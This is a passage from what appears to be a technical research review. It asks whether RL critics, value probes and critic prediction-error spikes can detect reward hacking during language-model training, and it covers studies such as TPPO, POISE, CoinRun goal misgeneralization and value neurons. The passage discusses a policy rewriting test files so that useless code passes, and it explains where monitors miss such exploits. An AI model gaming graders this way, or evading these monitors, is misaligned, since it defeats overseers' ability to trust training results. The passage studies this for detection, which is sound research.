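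In *Bringing Value Models Back*, Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) trained critics with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to predict the values of one frozen policy, ten times at each size. The errors were much the same at every size and varied sharply between repeated runs. The researchers argue that some value functions need more sequential computation than a transformer can do in one pass, so a bigger critic of the same kind wouldn't help much. This limit may explain some of the error, but it can't explain all of it, because changes to the training alone have made critics of the usual kind more accurate.

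### Repairs and their gains

*What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* proposed VC-PPO, one of the first methods for correcting a critic's estimates. VC-PPO pretrains the critic on responses from a fixed policy, because a critic copied from a reward model starts out scoring early tokens too low. Without pretraining, the critic's estimates rose over the course of a response regardless of what the policy wrote, which gave early tokens undeserved positive advantages. The policy learned to write shorter and shorter answers, and its reasoning collapsed.

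VC-PPO also sets $\lambda$ to 1 in the critic's target, while keeping a lower value for the policy. At the common setting of 0.95, the weight of the final reward shrinks by 5% with each token back from the end, so it is less than 1% for a token 100 places back.

Plain PPO scored 5.6% on problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) with a context of 8,000 tokens. Pretraining the critic raised the score to 29.4%, and adding the separate $\lambda$ raised it to 41.9%. (The paper's introduction gives a final score of 49.0%, but that figure seems to come from a run with twice the context.) Pretraining the critic for 100 steps worked better than for 50 or for 150, possibly because the critic had begun to overfit by 150.

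Those scores measure the policy and are weak evidence of whether the critic tracks value within a response. Setting $\lambda$ to 1 gives every state in a response the same target, which is the condition behind the variance term above. Li and colleagues used that setting and a short critic warm-up in their PPO runs, and the critic's estimates still flattened. Shan and colleagues adopted both of VC-PPO's techniques and found them insufficient.

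A critic can help training without being accurate. With $\lambda = 1$, subtracting any function of the state from the reward leaves the policy's expected update unchanged, so a poor critic mostly adds noise. This fits the finding by Wei and colleagues that critics help most when batches are small and noise is a serious problem. A critic that is useful for training may therefore be too inaccurate for monitoring.

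Li and colleagues propose SP³O to counter flattening. It applies the critic's loss at only three points in each response, 30%, 60% and 90% of the way through, with a fourth at 95% for long responses. The critic still produces an estimate at every token. After subtracting each response's average, SP³O reduced the critic's squared error relative to Monte Carlo values by 36%, 11% and 21% at the three main points. The policy's average mathematics score rose from 37.6% to 45.6% for the 4-billion-parameter model and from 48.5% to 50.5% for the 8-billion-parameter model.

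The benefit depended on how the points were spaced. Three randomly placed points gave a score of 36.6%, slightly worse than ordinary PPO, and most of the benefit disappeared when the number of points rose to 16. The reported gains in accuracy are also at the positions where the critic trained. A hack can begin anywhere in a response, so the accuracy of the estimates between those positions matters too.

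TPPO's critic outputs a small increment at every token and converts the running total into a probability, whereas an ordinary critic predicts each state's value separately. Adding increments matches how the true value changes, since each token adds to that value's log-odds.

Wang, Li and colleagues checked whether the critic's estimates moved in the same direction as the Monte Carlo values between points a tenth of a response apart. The ordinary critic was right 50.3% of the time early in training and 45.9% at the end, no better than chance. With a frozen policy, TPPO raised the figure from 50.7% to 52.7%. During full training, its lead over PPO was 3.9 to 6.8 percentage points after the first checkpoint. The policy's average mathematics score improved more, by 7.0 and 8.4 points for the two main models.

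The paper also reports that TPPO gets the sign of the advantage right 15 to 20 points more often. Much of this gain probably comes simply from TPPO's value estimates always lying strictly between 0 and 1. With a pass/fail grader and $\lambda = 1$, the advantage is $R - V_\phi(s_t)$, so any estimate in that range makes it positive for a pass and negative for a failure. An ordinary critic can predict 1.1 for a response that passes, which makes the advantage negative. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* also keeps estimates within the possible range of rewards, as one of its fixes, and concludes that the critic "is not an inherent weakness" of reinforcement learning for language models.

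Shan and colleagues had the critic reason in writing before giving a score from 0 to 10. The prompt tells it the policy's size and recent success rate. This critic estimated values more accurately than ordinary critics, and larger versions were more accurate. Even GPT-5 estimated the policy's chances of success poorly without enough information about the policy, so an off-the-shelf model probably can't replace a trained critic. Written reasoning might make the estimates easier for a human monitor to check. But the prompt asks how likely the policy is to solve the problem, and a critic that takes this literally would give a hack a low score until training on actual rewards corrected it.

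### Spotting an exploit prefix

Flattening hides the jump in value within a response, and that jump provides almost all of the signal when hacks are rare. In the earlier example, with an honest success rate of 0.30 and a hack rate of 0.01, the true value jumps by 0.69 when the policy rewrites the test file. If a flattened critic's estimate rose by a tenth as much, the increase would be 0.07, about half of the critic's average error in programming on the State Value Estimation Benchmark.

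Learning about a rare hack also does little to reduce the critic's loss. Suppose each hack in this example begins halfway through its response. A critic that predicts 0.30 everywhere has an average loss of about 0.213. Learning that the exploit prefix has a value of 1 would lower that loss by about 0.0025, or roughly 1%. Learning to predict the value of honest work more accurately would lower it far more, so the critic may well learn that first.

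On the other hand, a hack could be easier to recognize than a mathematical mistake. A critic has to follow a proof to see that a step is wrong, whereas a rewritten test file is conspicuous, looks similar from one problem to the next, and leads to the same reward nearly every time. The tests of direction also include many small changes. Even the stricter version in *TPPO* includes any change larger than one standard error, which is at most about 0.06 with 128 continuations. A critic might fail on small changes and still detect a jump of 0.69. The evidence on large changes in mathematics is discouraging, but it consists mainly of plots and selected examples.

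Ordinary training choices can distort the estimates as well. In *EasyPPO*, Zhou, Mang and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when developers discard responses that hit the length limit. The critic then learns the expected reward of only the responses that finish. If 40% of responses hit the limit and half of the others pass, the true value at the prompt is 0.30, but the critic learns 0.50. Its estimates can rise while the overall pass rate falls, and a monitor might mistake this for hacking. The fix is to exclude those responses from the policy's updates but keep them in the critic's.

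Zhou and colleagues also found that prompts whose rewards vary widely can dominate the critic's updates, so they divide each prompt's loss by the standard deviation of its rewards. This might help a monitor. If only one of 16 responses to a hard prompt passes, and it does so by hacking, the standard deviation is 0.24, compared with 0.5 for a prompt on which half the responses pass, so the hard prompt would get about twice the weight.

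All these accuracy figures come from tasks on which the grader was presumably sound. Most are mathematics problems with a known final answer, and *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* drops the drift penalty on the grounds that its rule-based reward can't be hacked the way a reward model can. Hacks are most likely to have occurred in the programming part of the State Value Estimation Benchmark, but the benchmark doesn't separate them from legitimate passes. No published test seems to have measured a critic's accuracy on hacked states.

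The closest evidence comes from *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025), which deals with reward models. It found that very large rewards make it harder for the critic to learn the value function, probably because they make returns more variable, and that hacking is more likely when rewards are high. A critic could therefore be least accurate on the hacks that a reward model overrates most. Bounding the reward, as the paper proposes, should reduce this problem.

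Measuring a critic's accuracy on exploits directly wouldn't be hard. Researchers could plant a loophole, as Deng and colleagues did, collect exploit prefixes during a run, and compare the critic's value estimates for those prefixes with the average reward of continuations sampled from them.

Sampling continuations could also back up the critic. If a hack always works, five continuations from its exploit prefix will all pass. From a state with a value of 0.30, all five would pass about 0.2% of the time. Sampling nine continuations at every reasoning step made training iterations up to twice as slow for the 7-billion-parameter model in *VinePPO*, but a monitor could sample only at suspicious points, such as an edit to a test file. All five continuations would also pass from an honest solution that is nearly finished, so someone would still have to look at what the policy had done.

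## Whether the critic's expectation is also the policy's

In most language-model training, the critic is a separate network, and the policy doesn't receive the critic's output when choosing the next token. The critic's estimates affect the policy only through the advantages that scale the policy's updates. A high estimate on an exploit prefix therefore shows that the critic has learned to associate such text with reward, but not that the policy's activations represent the coming reward or that the policy hacks because of it.

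Whether the policy shares the critic's expectation hardly matters to someone who only wants a forecast, because an accurate estimate is useful either way. But in a run without a critic, a monitor would have to rely on a value probe, which works only if the policy's activations contain enough information to predict reward. The policy then "expects" reward in a weak sense. In a stronger sense, it also acts on this information, so changing the information would change what the policy writes. Most of the evidence concerns prediction, which is much easier to show.

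### The coin and the wall

The clearest case of a critic and a policy learning different things comes from CoinRun, a video game in which an agent runs past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) used PPO to train agents on 100,000 generated levels. The coin was always at the far right, next to a wall, and reaching it earned a reward of 10 and ended the episode. When they placed the coin randomly instead, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

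To find out what the critic had learned, the researchers compared its estimates on 950 images from different points in the levels, with and without a coin in view. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. Maps of the pixels that most affected the estimate highlighted the end wall at least as much as the coin.

The researchers then made the end wall permeable, and the agents ran straight through it all 114 times they reached it. In a typical episode, the critic's estimate peaked when the agent was just to the left of the wall, so an agent that sought out the states its critic rated highest would have stopped at the wall or come back to it. Langosco and colleagues conclude that the actor had learned to move right, while the critic had learned to value the wall.

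In training, moving right, reaching the wall and getting the coin always happened together, so the actor and critic could both do well without learning the same goal. PPO also doesn't train the actor to seek states with high value estimates. These agents trained with $\lambda = 0.95$, which lets the critic's errors affect the policy's expected update, but the actor and critic still learned different things.

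A permeable wall is unlike anything the agents had encountered in training, so the experiment doesn't show how much actors and critics differ on familiar states. But a new exploit is also unfamiliar, and an early warning has to work in unfamiliar states. For example, a language-model critic might give high estimates when it sees the message "all tests passed", while the policy has learned to edit the test file. The estimates would be accurate as long as the message appeared whenever the policy edited the file. If someone hid the message, the estimate might drop while the policy kept editing the file.

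### Probing both networks in Pong

An actor that doesn't follow the critic's estimate may still contain an estimate of its own. In *Finding the estimate of the value of a state in RL agents*, Dumas, Laurito and colleagues looked for one in PPO agents that play Pong against each other. They mainly studied an agent with separate value and policy networks, and trained two kinds of probe on each network's activations.

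One kind of probe needed no labels. Pong is a zero-sum game, so if a position is worth $v$ to one player, it should be worth $-v$ to the other. The researchers ran both players' views of the same moment through the network and trained the probe to make its two outputs sum to zero. An extra term in the loss discouraged the probe from always outputting zero. With some versions of that term, the method found a direction in late layers of the value network that behaved like the value.

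In the policy network, the same method found features representing which side the ball was on and which side it was approaching. Both features flip when the players swap views, so they fit the probe's objective about as well as the value does. They were also more prominent in the activations than the value was.

The other kind of probe learned to reproduce the value network's output, and it could recover the value from the policy network. But this doesn't show that the policy itself estimates value. The value of a position in Pong depends largely on where the ball is and where it is going, and a policy needs both pieces of information to play at all. The probe could have learned from the value network's output how to combine them into an estimate that the policy never computes.

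Dumas and colleagues describe their work as an initial exploration. They didn't measure how accurate the probes were, and the value network that supplied the labels evaluated the game poorly. Its estimates stayed nearly even until the ball had passed the agent.

### What a shared trunk changes

Actors and critics benefit from learning different things, because choosing an action and predicting reward require different information. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with an agent that inspects parts on an assembly line. The agent earns more for a correct decision than for a mistake, and the episode ends early if it accepts a defective part. To act perfectly, it only needs to know which parts to accept and which to reject. To predict the remaining reward, the critic also needs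 to track how many parts are left. The agent can't work out from the expected reward alone whether the part in front of it is defective.

The researchers then measured what real actors and critics learn in Procgen, a set of 16 games that includes CoinRun. They estimated the mutual information between a network's internal features and several properties of the game, which is how much the features reveal about each property. The table shows how the mutual information changed when PPO agents had separate actor and critic networks instead of a shared trunk.

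| What the features reveal | Actor | Critic |
|---|---|---|
| The reward still to come | +37% | +41% |
| Which training level the agent is in | −20% | +35% |
| Which action the agent took between two moments | +23% | −48% |
| Whether two moments are consecutive | −96% | +324% |

Most of this fits the assembly-line example. The actor's features came to carry more information about actions, and the critic's more about how the game unfolds. The first row is surprising because the actor's features gained information about reward, rather than losing it, once the critic's loss no longer shaped them.

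Garcin and colleagues traced this gain to the data. With a separate critic, training pushed the policy toward situations in which the screen contained more information about the coming reward. The share of that information captured by the actor's features hardly changed. Someone monitoring a language model could similarly misread a value probe that becomes more accurate during training. The model's responses may just have become easier to judge without the policy tracking reward any better, for example because many of them now contain an obvious hack that always passes.

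In a shared trunk, the critic's loss adjusts the same weights that produce the policy's features, so training puts information about reward where the policy can use it, though the policy may not do so. For example, if a CoinRun agent's trunk computes one feature for open space to the right and another for nearness to the wall, the policy's output layer could rely on the open space and the value head on the wall. Langosco and colleagues built their actor and critic on a shared trunk, and the critic's value for the wall still didn't match the actor's behavior.

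To see how this can happen, suppose that both heads are linear, and let $h$ be the trunk's output. The policy head computes a vector of action scores, $Uh$, and the value head computes the value estimate, $w^{\top}h$. Adding a vector $d$ to $h$ changes the value estimate by $w^{\top}d$, but it leaves the action probabilities unchanged if $Ud$ has the same entry for every action. When there are few actions and many features, many vectors $d$ have this property. A language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens, so almost any change to $h$ will shift some of the probabilities, but the shift may be too small to affect what the model writes.

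It also matters whether the critic's gradients reach the trunk. If the designers block them, as in the navigation system ADAPT, the value head is a probe and can use only information already in the trunk. If they don't, an accurate value head may only show that its own training put the information there. In either case, to find out whether the policy acts on this information, researchers have to alter the activations that carry the value estimate and check whether the policy's behaviour changes as they predicted.

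### Value neurons and dopamine neurons

*Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models* (Demircan, Saanum and colleagues, 2024) describes an early intervention of this kind on a language model. The researchers had Llama 3 70B play small games described in its prompt. One game had 30 rounds, and in each the model chose left or right twice and then received a reward. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into features, only a few of which are active at a time. One feature's activity correlated at 0.58 with the prediction errors of a simple reinforcement-learning algorithm fitted to the model's choices.

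Switching off that one feature made the model play worse and less like the algorithm, but switching off the feature least related to prediction errors did not make its play less like the algorithm's. A language model can therefore represent something like a prediction error and use it to choose actions. However, the reward in these games was a number given in the prompt during play, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model represents the reward that shaped its weights during training.

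Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, come closer to the training reward. They studied several models, including versions of Qwen-2.5 that had gone through reinforcement learning with checkable answers. Their value probe is a small network with 1,024 hidden units that estimates value from the activations of one layer. Only the probe's weights change during its training.

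The probe is trained to minimize the sum of its squared prediction errors, so each estimate has to agree with the next one, and the last has to agree with the outcome. Xu and colleagues chose this over fitting every estimate directly to the outcome, which can lead a probe to rely on fixed properties of the question. Direct fitting also gives every state in a response the same target, which is one of the causes of Value Flattening. But they tested the value probe mainly at the start and end of responses, and monitoring requires it to work in between.

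To prune the probe, the researchers next ranked its inputs by the total size of their weights and removed more and more of the lowest-ranked ones. Even with 99% of the inputs gone, the probe predicted success about as well as before. They call the remaining inputs value neurons, and each is a single coordinate of the model's activation vector.

The probe was scored by AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is chance. Before the model had written anything, the probe's AUC averaged 0.67 across four models and two benchmarks. Question length alone gave 0.62, and on the smallest model it beat the probe on both benchmarks. Much of what the probe picks up at this stage may therefore be how hard the question looks. On another set of mathematics problems, the probe's AUC at the last token of a response was mostly above 0.8.

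The researchers set the top 1% of value neurons in a single layer of a 7-billion-parameter model to zero. The model had scored 75.2% on MATH500, a set of competition mathematics problems. Its accuracy fell to between 1.2% and 37.0%, depending on the layer, with an average of 20.3% over four layers. Zeroing the same number of random neurons left it at 74.6% on average.

Two further comparisons make ordinary damage a less likely explanation. A probe trained to predict the next token, with the same architecture and pruning procedure, selected almost entirely different neurons, and zeroing those left accuracy at 76.4%. Zeroing value neurons in one layer lowered accuracy on grade-school mathematics from 93.0% to 52.8% but affected factual recall much less, with one benchmark rising from 42.6% to 46.2% and another falling from 27.2% to 24.2%.

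The ablation shows that these neurons matter for reasoning, but not that they matter because they carry a value estimate. When the researchers zeroed the neurons in layer 5, the model lost nearly all its ability to do mathematics. If the neurons held only a forecast of success, losing them might make the model badly calibrated or less likely to check its work, but it is hard to see why it would do that much damage. The same neurons probably carry other information that reasoning needs.

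Xu and colleagues call the interventions preliminary. They note that probes trained on different responses might select different neurons, and that the selected neurons may overlap with coordinates whose activations are unusually large. They thank Nell Watson for an independent, pre-registered replication but don't give its results. A more specific test, which they propose as a next step, would be to push the estimate up or down by small amounts and check whether behaviour changes predictably.

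The same paper describes "dopamine neurons", named after the brain cells that signal errors in predicting reward. To find them, the researchers used Monte Carlo values to calculate how much each paragraph of a response changed the model's chance of success. They trained a second probe to predict changes larger than 0.3 from the activations, and pruned it in the same way as the first. One neuron peaked when the model found a key step in a problem and dipped when the model made a mistake.

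An exploit prefix that raises the chance of passing from 0.31 to 1 would easily exceed that threshold. But the probe's predictions correlated only weakly with the measured changes, with an average rank correlation of 0.28 across the layers of one model. The method also rescales each activation using its average over the whole response, so a monitor would need a different version to work while the policy is still generating its response.

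The probe was nonetheless useful for guiding a model's reasoning. When it chose among four candidate continuations at each paragraph, accuracy on MATH500 averaged 72.3% across three models, compared with 66.1% for random choice. (Using a probe as a reward during training raises problems of its own, which come up later.)

### A probe in place of the critic

Probes on a policy's activations have also replaced the critic in training. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (Choi, Ahn et al., 2026) introduced POISE, which samples two responses to each prompt. For each response, it averages the policy's activations over the last few tokens of the prompt and the last few tokens of the reasoning. A linear regression then estimates the expected reward for that prompt from the averaged activations and three measures of how uncertain the policy was about its tokens, so POISE needs no separate value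 network.

The estimate can't come from the same response that it helps to score. A baseline may depend on the prompt, but if it also depends on the response, it biases the policy's update. POISE therefore swaps the two responses:

$$\hat{A}^{(1)} = R^{(1)} - g(\phi^{(2)}), \qquad \hat{A}^{(2)} = R^{(2)} - g(\phi^{(1)})$$

Here $R^{(i)}$ is the reward of response $i$, $\phi^{(i)}$ is the list of numbers taken from it, and $g$ is the regression. The regression also trains on swapped pairs, where it predicts the reward of one response from the activations of the other. After each batch, Choi and colleagues refit it on recent data to keep it current as the policy changes. Without the swap, the method scored 40.7% on a set of mathematics benchmarks, compared with 50.1% for the full method and 49.3% for PPO with a critic.

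The researchers compared the probe's accuracy with that of a trained critic based on the same model as the policy. They used four models, including one with 120 billion parameters, and five datasets covering mathematics, coding, tool use and instruction following. The reference value for each prompt was the average reward of eight sampled responses. The probe had a lower average error than the critic in 16 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset, and a higher correlation with the reference values in 18.

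| Model and dataset | Critic: average error | Probe: average error | Critic: correlation | Probe: correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, mathematics (DAPO-Math) | 0.262 | 0.141 | 0.676 | 0.870 |
| Qwen3-4B, coding (AceCoder) | 0.499 | 0.234 | 0.056 | 0.612 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, coding (AceCoder) | 0.222 | 0.233 | 0.602 | 0.623 |

An error of 0.141 is quite small for this test. Each reference value comes from only eight responses, so even a perfect estimate would miss by about 0.14 on average for a prompt that the policy solves half the time. But the comparison favours the probe, because the critic saw only the prompt, while the probe also had activations and uncertainty measures from a full attempt at the problem. When the researchers tested the inputs separately, the reasoning activations were the most informative, followed by the uncertainty measures. The prompt activations, which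 are closest to the critic's input, were much less informative.

POISE is in some ways better evidence about the policy than an accurate value head on a shared trunk. Its regression doesn't send gradients into the policy, so it uses only information that the policy's activations already contain. Because the regression is linear, it also has less capacity than a larger probe to compute the value itself. But it doesn't show whether the policy acts on that information.

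POISE's probe has a more practical limitation for catching hacks. It produces one estimate per prompt, after the response is complete, so it can't show where in a response the expected reward jumped. The swap also makes rare hacks harder to detect. Suppose the hack rate is 0.01 on every prompt and the honest success rate is 0.30. When one response is a successful hack, the other has only about a 0.31 probability of passing, and the other's reward is the target for the hack's activations. The regression therefore learns to predict about 0.31 for a response that is certain to pass.

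A monitor could avoid this by training a second probe to predict each response's own reward. This wouldn't bias the policy as long as the probe's estimates weren't used in the policy's updates. Choi and colleagues suggest future work on token-level estimates and on tracking how the estimate changes from turn to turn in agentic tasks.

### Reward or correctness

We can't tell from any of these language-model probes whether a policy's activations encode the reward it will get or the correctness of its answer. Xu et al. and Choi et al. both trained their probes on tasks where a correct answer earned 1 and an incorrect answer earned 0. When reward and correctness agree on every example, a probe trained to predict one is identical to a probe trained to predict the other. Neither a larger dataset of the same kind nor a more accurate probe would help.

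Other properties could also explain part of the probes' success, such as how difficult the problem looks, how confident the model is, or whether the response is complete. In Pong, the probe without labels tracked the ball's position because that fitted the training objective. A language-model probe could similarly track a sign of correctness, and nobody would notice until reward no longer matched correctness.

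Weak evidence suggests that models represent correctness, or something close to it, before they are trained on reward. Xu and colleagues ran their procedure on Qwen-2.5-7B before reinforcement learning and on two models trained from it. Judging by the paper's overlap scores, at the strictest level of pruning the base model shared roughly 44% of its value neurons with each trained model, compared with about 1% under random selection. The base model had not yet trained on those rewards, so the shared neurons probably already carried information about difficulty or likely correctness. The overlap can't rule out that reinforcement learning changed what they carry.

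A few hacks in the test data wouldn't show whether a probe tracks reward or correctness, because they would barely affect the usual accuracy figures. At the same hack rate of 0.01 and honest success rate of 0.30, successful hacks make up about 3% of the responses that pass. If a probe that tracks correctness has an AUC of 0.80 on honest responses and scores hacks like ordinary failures, its AUC for predicting reward would fall only to about 0.79.

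Whether a probe tracks reward or correctness determines which change a monitor should look for. If it tracks reward, its estimate should rise when the policy starts a hack that works. Such a probe could stand in for a missing critic, but like the critic, it would give hacks and honest solutions the same high score. If the probe tracks correctness, its estimate should fall on the same hack. That fall alone would look like an ordinary failure, but in a run with a critic, the critic's estimate should be high at the same moment. The gap between the two would estimate the chance of a hack, much as the gap between proxy and gold values does.

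### A test with a known loophole

An experiment could separate the two possibilities by using tasks where reward and correctness disagree. It would need programming problems with a planted loophole, like those of Deng and colleagues, and a reliable gold check alongside the flawed grader. (PRIME, one of the forecasting experiments described later, measures correctness and acceptance by the proxy separately.) Researchers would first train a value probe on the policy's activations using only tasks without the loophole, so that no hack could influence it. They would then apply it to four kinds of response:

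| Response | Proxy reward | Correct? | If the probe tracks reward | If it tracks correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest solution | 1 | Yes | High | High |
| Failed attempt | 0 | No | Low | Low |
| Successful hack | 1 | No | High | Low |
| Correct solution that the grader rejects | 0 | Yes | Low | High |

A probe might give hacks a low score only because they look unlike its training data, which could be mistaken for tracking correctness. The last row guards against this mistake by using correct solutions that the grader rejects. These look like normal work, so a probe that tracks correctness should score them highly. Researchers could produce such cases by altering tests, as *ImpossibleBench* does. They would also have to train the policy with the altered tests for a while, because it would be unlikely to expect a rejection it had never experienced.

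The probe's training data must exclude hacks, because a probe trained on hacks labelled with their proxy reward could learn to recognize edited test files and score them highly, regardless of what the policy's activations represented before. The supervised Pong probes had the same problem.

To find out when the estimate changes within a response, researchers could compare it with Monte Carlo values on exploit prefixes. This would follow the test suggested for critics, except that both the flawed grader and the gold check would score each continuation. Once the policy has rewritten the test file so that a useless program passes, nearly all continuations should pass the flawed grader and few should pass the gold check. At a hack rate of 0.01, collecting 100 hacks would take about 10,000 responses.

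Even a clear result on this test might reflect the text more than the policy. A model that has never trained in the environment could read the edited test file in the response and infer that the tests will now pass. To help rule this out, researchers could train two copies of the same model on the same tasks, one with the loophole open and one with it closed so that hacks earn no reward. They would fit a separate probe to each copy, using the same loophole-free tasks, and give both copies the same exploit prefixes. If the estimate is higher in the copy that was rewarded for hacking, the difference must come from what that copy learned in training. If the estimates are the same, the probes are probably picking up something that any reader of the text could infer.

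The remaining step is to test whether the policy acts on the estimate. When the policy opens the test file, researchers could shift its activations slightly in the direction that raises the probe's output, then count how often it goes on to edit the file. Shifts of the same size in random directions would serve as a control. If the hack rate changed only with the probe's direction, while honest performance stayed about the same, that would be good evidence that the policy's expectation of reward affects whether it hacks. A general loss of ability, like the one that followed the removal of value neurons, would not be good evidence of this.

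If the probe tracks the wrong property, a small amount of new data might correct it. In CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels made the agents much more likely to pursue the coin itself. Training a probe on a few hacks labelled as incorrect might similarly teach it to separate correctness from reward. But the labels would have to come from known exploits, and the probe might learn to recognize only those.

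## Spikes in the critic's prediction error

PPO computes the critic's prediction errors at every update, so a monitor could log them with almost no extra computation. The spike from a new exploit should be temporary, because the critic learns to predict the reward as the policy repeats the exploit. Whether the spike is detectable depends on how noisy the errors are without hacking and how quickly the critic learns.

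### One hack in a hundred responses

Suppose again that the pass/fail grader has an honest success rate of 0.30 and the critic correctly predicts 0.30 at the prompt. A pass gives an error of 0.70 and a failure gives −0.30, so the mean squared error is 0.30 × 0.49 + 0.70 × 0.09 = 0.210. If 1% of responses are successful hacks and the critic still predicts 0.30, the pass rate becomes 0.307 and the mean squared error rises to about 0.213. In a batch of 512 responses, that increase is only a third of a standard error. Averaging over about 75 batches would bring it to three standard errors, but only if the hack rate stayed at 1% throughout.

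The error also tells us nothing here that the pass rate doesn't. If the critic predicts $V$ and a share $p$ of responses pass, then

$$\text{mean squared error} = V^2 + (1-2V)\,p$$

For a fixed $V$, this is linear in the pass rate. When $V$ is above 0.5, the slope is negative, so a hack that raises the pass rate on easy prompts lowers the error.

The signal is much clearer on prompts that the policy almost never solves. With an honest success rate of 0.01, the same 1% of hacks doubles the mean squared error from 0.010 to 0.020, an increase of more than two standard errors for 512 responses. A monitor should therefore track the hardest prompts separately.

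Reward models can produce far larger spikes because their scores often have no upper limit. Suppose typical responses score 1 on average with a variance of 1, the critic predicts 1, and a hack scores 10. Hacks at a rate of 1% raise the mean squared error from 1.0 to 1.8, which is about 13 standard errors for 512 responses. The average reward rises only from 1.00 to 1.09, or about two standard errors. But the variance of the rewards would rise almost as much as the critic's error, and five responses scoring 10 would stand out in any list of the highest scores. (MCVL, a method that the next section describes, uses surprising rewards as a trigger for a closer check.)

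### Errors on single responses

With no discounting and no drift penalty, the prediction errors along a response add up to the final reward minus the estimate at the prompt. A hack and an honest solution that earn the same reward on the same prompt therefore have the same total error, but the error can occur at different points in the response.

Before the critic has learned an exploit, it probably scores useless code with a rigged test like a failed attempt, so its estimate stays low until the reward arrives and nearly all of the prediction error falls on the last token. On an honest solution, a good critic's estimate rises earlier, so the last error is small. Once the critic has learned the exploit, the large error moves back to the exploit prefix, where the estimate now jumps. Xu and colleagues describe "dopamine neurons" that track this kind of jump inside a policy.

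A monitor could therefore list the responses with the largest errors at the last token. In *Unlocking the Critic*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) give some idea of how many honest responses would be on that list. They trained a critic for 800 PPO steps on mathematics, adjusted its last estimate on each response for length, and set a threshold so that the critic passed as many responses as the answer checker did. The two agreed on 93.4% of 512 responses and disagreed on about 34. Because both passed the same number, about half of the disagreements must have been responses that the checker passed despite the critic's low estimate.

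That makes about 17 surprising passes per batch. If the list also included five hacks, roughly one in four responses on it would be a hack. Someone who instead read every response that passed would find about one hack per 54 responses, given this policy's success rate of 53.5%.

This estimate is probably optimistic, because it comes from a mature critic and from the same responses that set the threshold. Much of the critic's accuracy also came from recognizing hard problems. Given a correct and an incorrect finished attempt at the same problem, it ranked the correct one higher about 75% of the time, while the critic from step 100 did so only 61% of the time. The method also misses hacks that look like good work. A polished answer that exploits a reward model's biases might get a high estimate from the start and cause no spike in prediction error.

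Errors in the middle of a response are harder to use, since Wang, Li and colleagues found that an ordinary critic predicted the direction of changes no better than chance. Measuring the error over a longer stretch might help. *Knowing When to Ask* (2026), which trains models to use tools, measures the change in the critic's estimate from the start of a segment to its end. It notes that the sign of this change is reliable only if both estimates are accurate. For an agent, a natural segment to check would be one that edits a test file.

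### After the hack takes over

The next table shows the original example, with $q = 0.30$, as the hack rate grows. One column is for a critic that always predicts the current pass rate, and the other is for a critic that never changes its prediction.

| Hack rate | Pass rate | Squared error if the critic keeps up | Squared error if it still predicts 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300 | 0.210 | 0.210 |
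| 0.01 | 0.307 | 0.213 | 0.213 |
| 0.10 | 0.370 | 0.233 | 0.238 |
| 0.30 | 0.510 | 0.250 | 0.294 |
| 0.50 | 0.650 | 0.228 | 0.350 |
| 0.90 | 0.930 | 0.065 | 0.462 |

If the critic's estimates keep up with the rising pass rate, its error peaks when half of the responses pass and then falls. At a hack rate of 0.90, 93% of responses pass, so the outcome variance is 0.93 × 0.07, or about 0.065, less than a third of what it was before the hacking began. Anyone who first checked the critic at this stage would see an unusually low loss. A low loss is therefore no evidence of safety, and a falling loss may mean that an exploit has become reliable.

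An alarm set three standard errors above the original 0.210 would typically go off at a hack rate of about 10%. That could still be a useful early warning if onset means a hack rate of 50%, the level Deng and colleagues used. But an alarm on the pass rate would go off at about the same point.

Freezing a copy of the critic would keep the error from falling, as the last column shows. But its error would rise just as much if honest success climbed to 0.93. Frozen critics also go out of date. Li, Li and colleagues applied one to responses from policies that kept training for about 300 steps. In the healthy runs, it ranked correct responses above incorrect ones about as well at the end as at the start, but the best threshold for separating them varied between 0.33 and 0.64. A frozen critic might therefore still pick out surprising responses, but changes in its average error would be hard to interpret.

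### Explained variance

Critic loss depends on how varied the rewards are as well as on how good the critic is. Explained variance (EV) adjusts for this by comparing the variance of the critic's errors with the variance of the rewards $G$:

$$\mathrm{EV} = 1 - \frac{\operatorname{Var}(G - V_\phi(s))}{\operatorname{Var}(G)}$$

An EV of 1 means perfect prediction, and an EV of 0 means that the critic does no better than a constant. EV can also be negative. When $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ are both 1, $G - V_\phi(s)$ is the advantage, so, as *Le Critique* notes, EV directly measures how much the critic reduces the variance of the advantages. In that paper's experiments, critics with information that the policy lacked had a higher EV in every environment. Such critics would leave less background noise, making a spike easier to detect, but a critic that has access to the tests might also predict the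 exploit, in which case its prediction error would not spike.

*EVPO* uses EV to decide when to trust the critic. It treats each reward as the true value of the state plus random noise from how the policy finishes the response. Let $P_A$ be the variance of the critic's own errors, $P_B$ the variance of the true values across states, and $N$ the variance of the noise. The variance of $G - V_\phi$ is then $P_A + N$ and the variance of $G$ is $P_B + N$, which gives

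$$\mathrm{EV} = \frac{P_B - P_A}{P_B + N}$$

EV is positive exactly when the critic's errors vary less than the values it is meant to estimate. At each training step, EVPO subtracts the critic's estimates from the rewards if EV is positive, and otherwise subtracts the average reward, as GRPO does. EVPO beat both PPO and GRPO on all four tasks in the paper. On Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, its success rate was 60.4%, compared with 31.4% for PPO and 15.6% for GRPO. Moving the switching threshold above or below zero lowered performance.

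EVPO is meant to improve training, and the paper doesn't test EV as a warning of hacking. Its authors also caution that EV may behave differently with learned reward models. But the experiments show how much EV varies in ordinary training. With PPO on Sokoban, EV stayed low for about the first 150 steps. On three of the four tasks, EVPO relied increasingly on the critic as training went on. On FrozenLake, this trend reversed around step 80, when the policy stopped improving.

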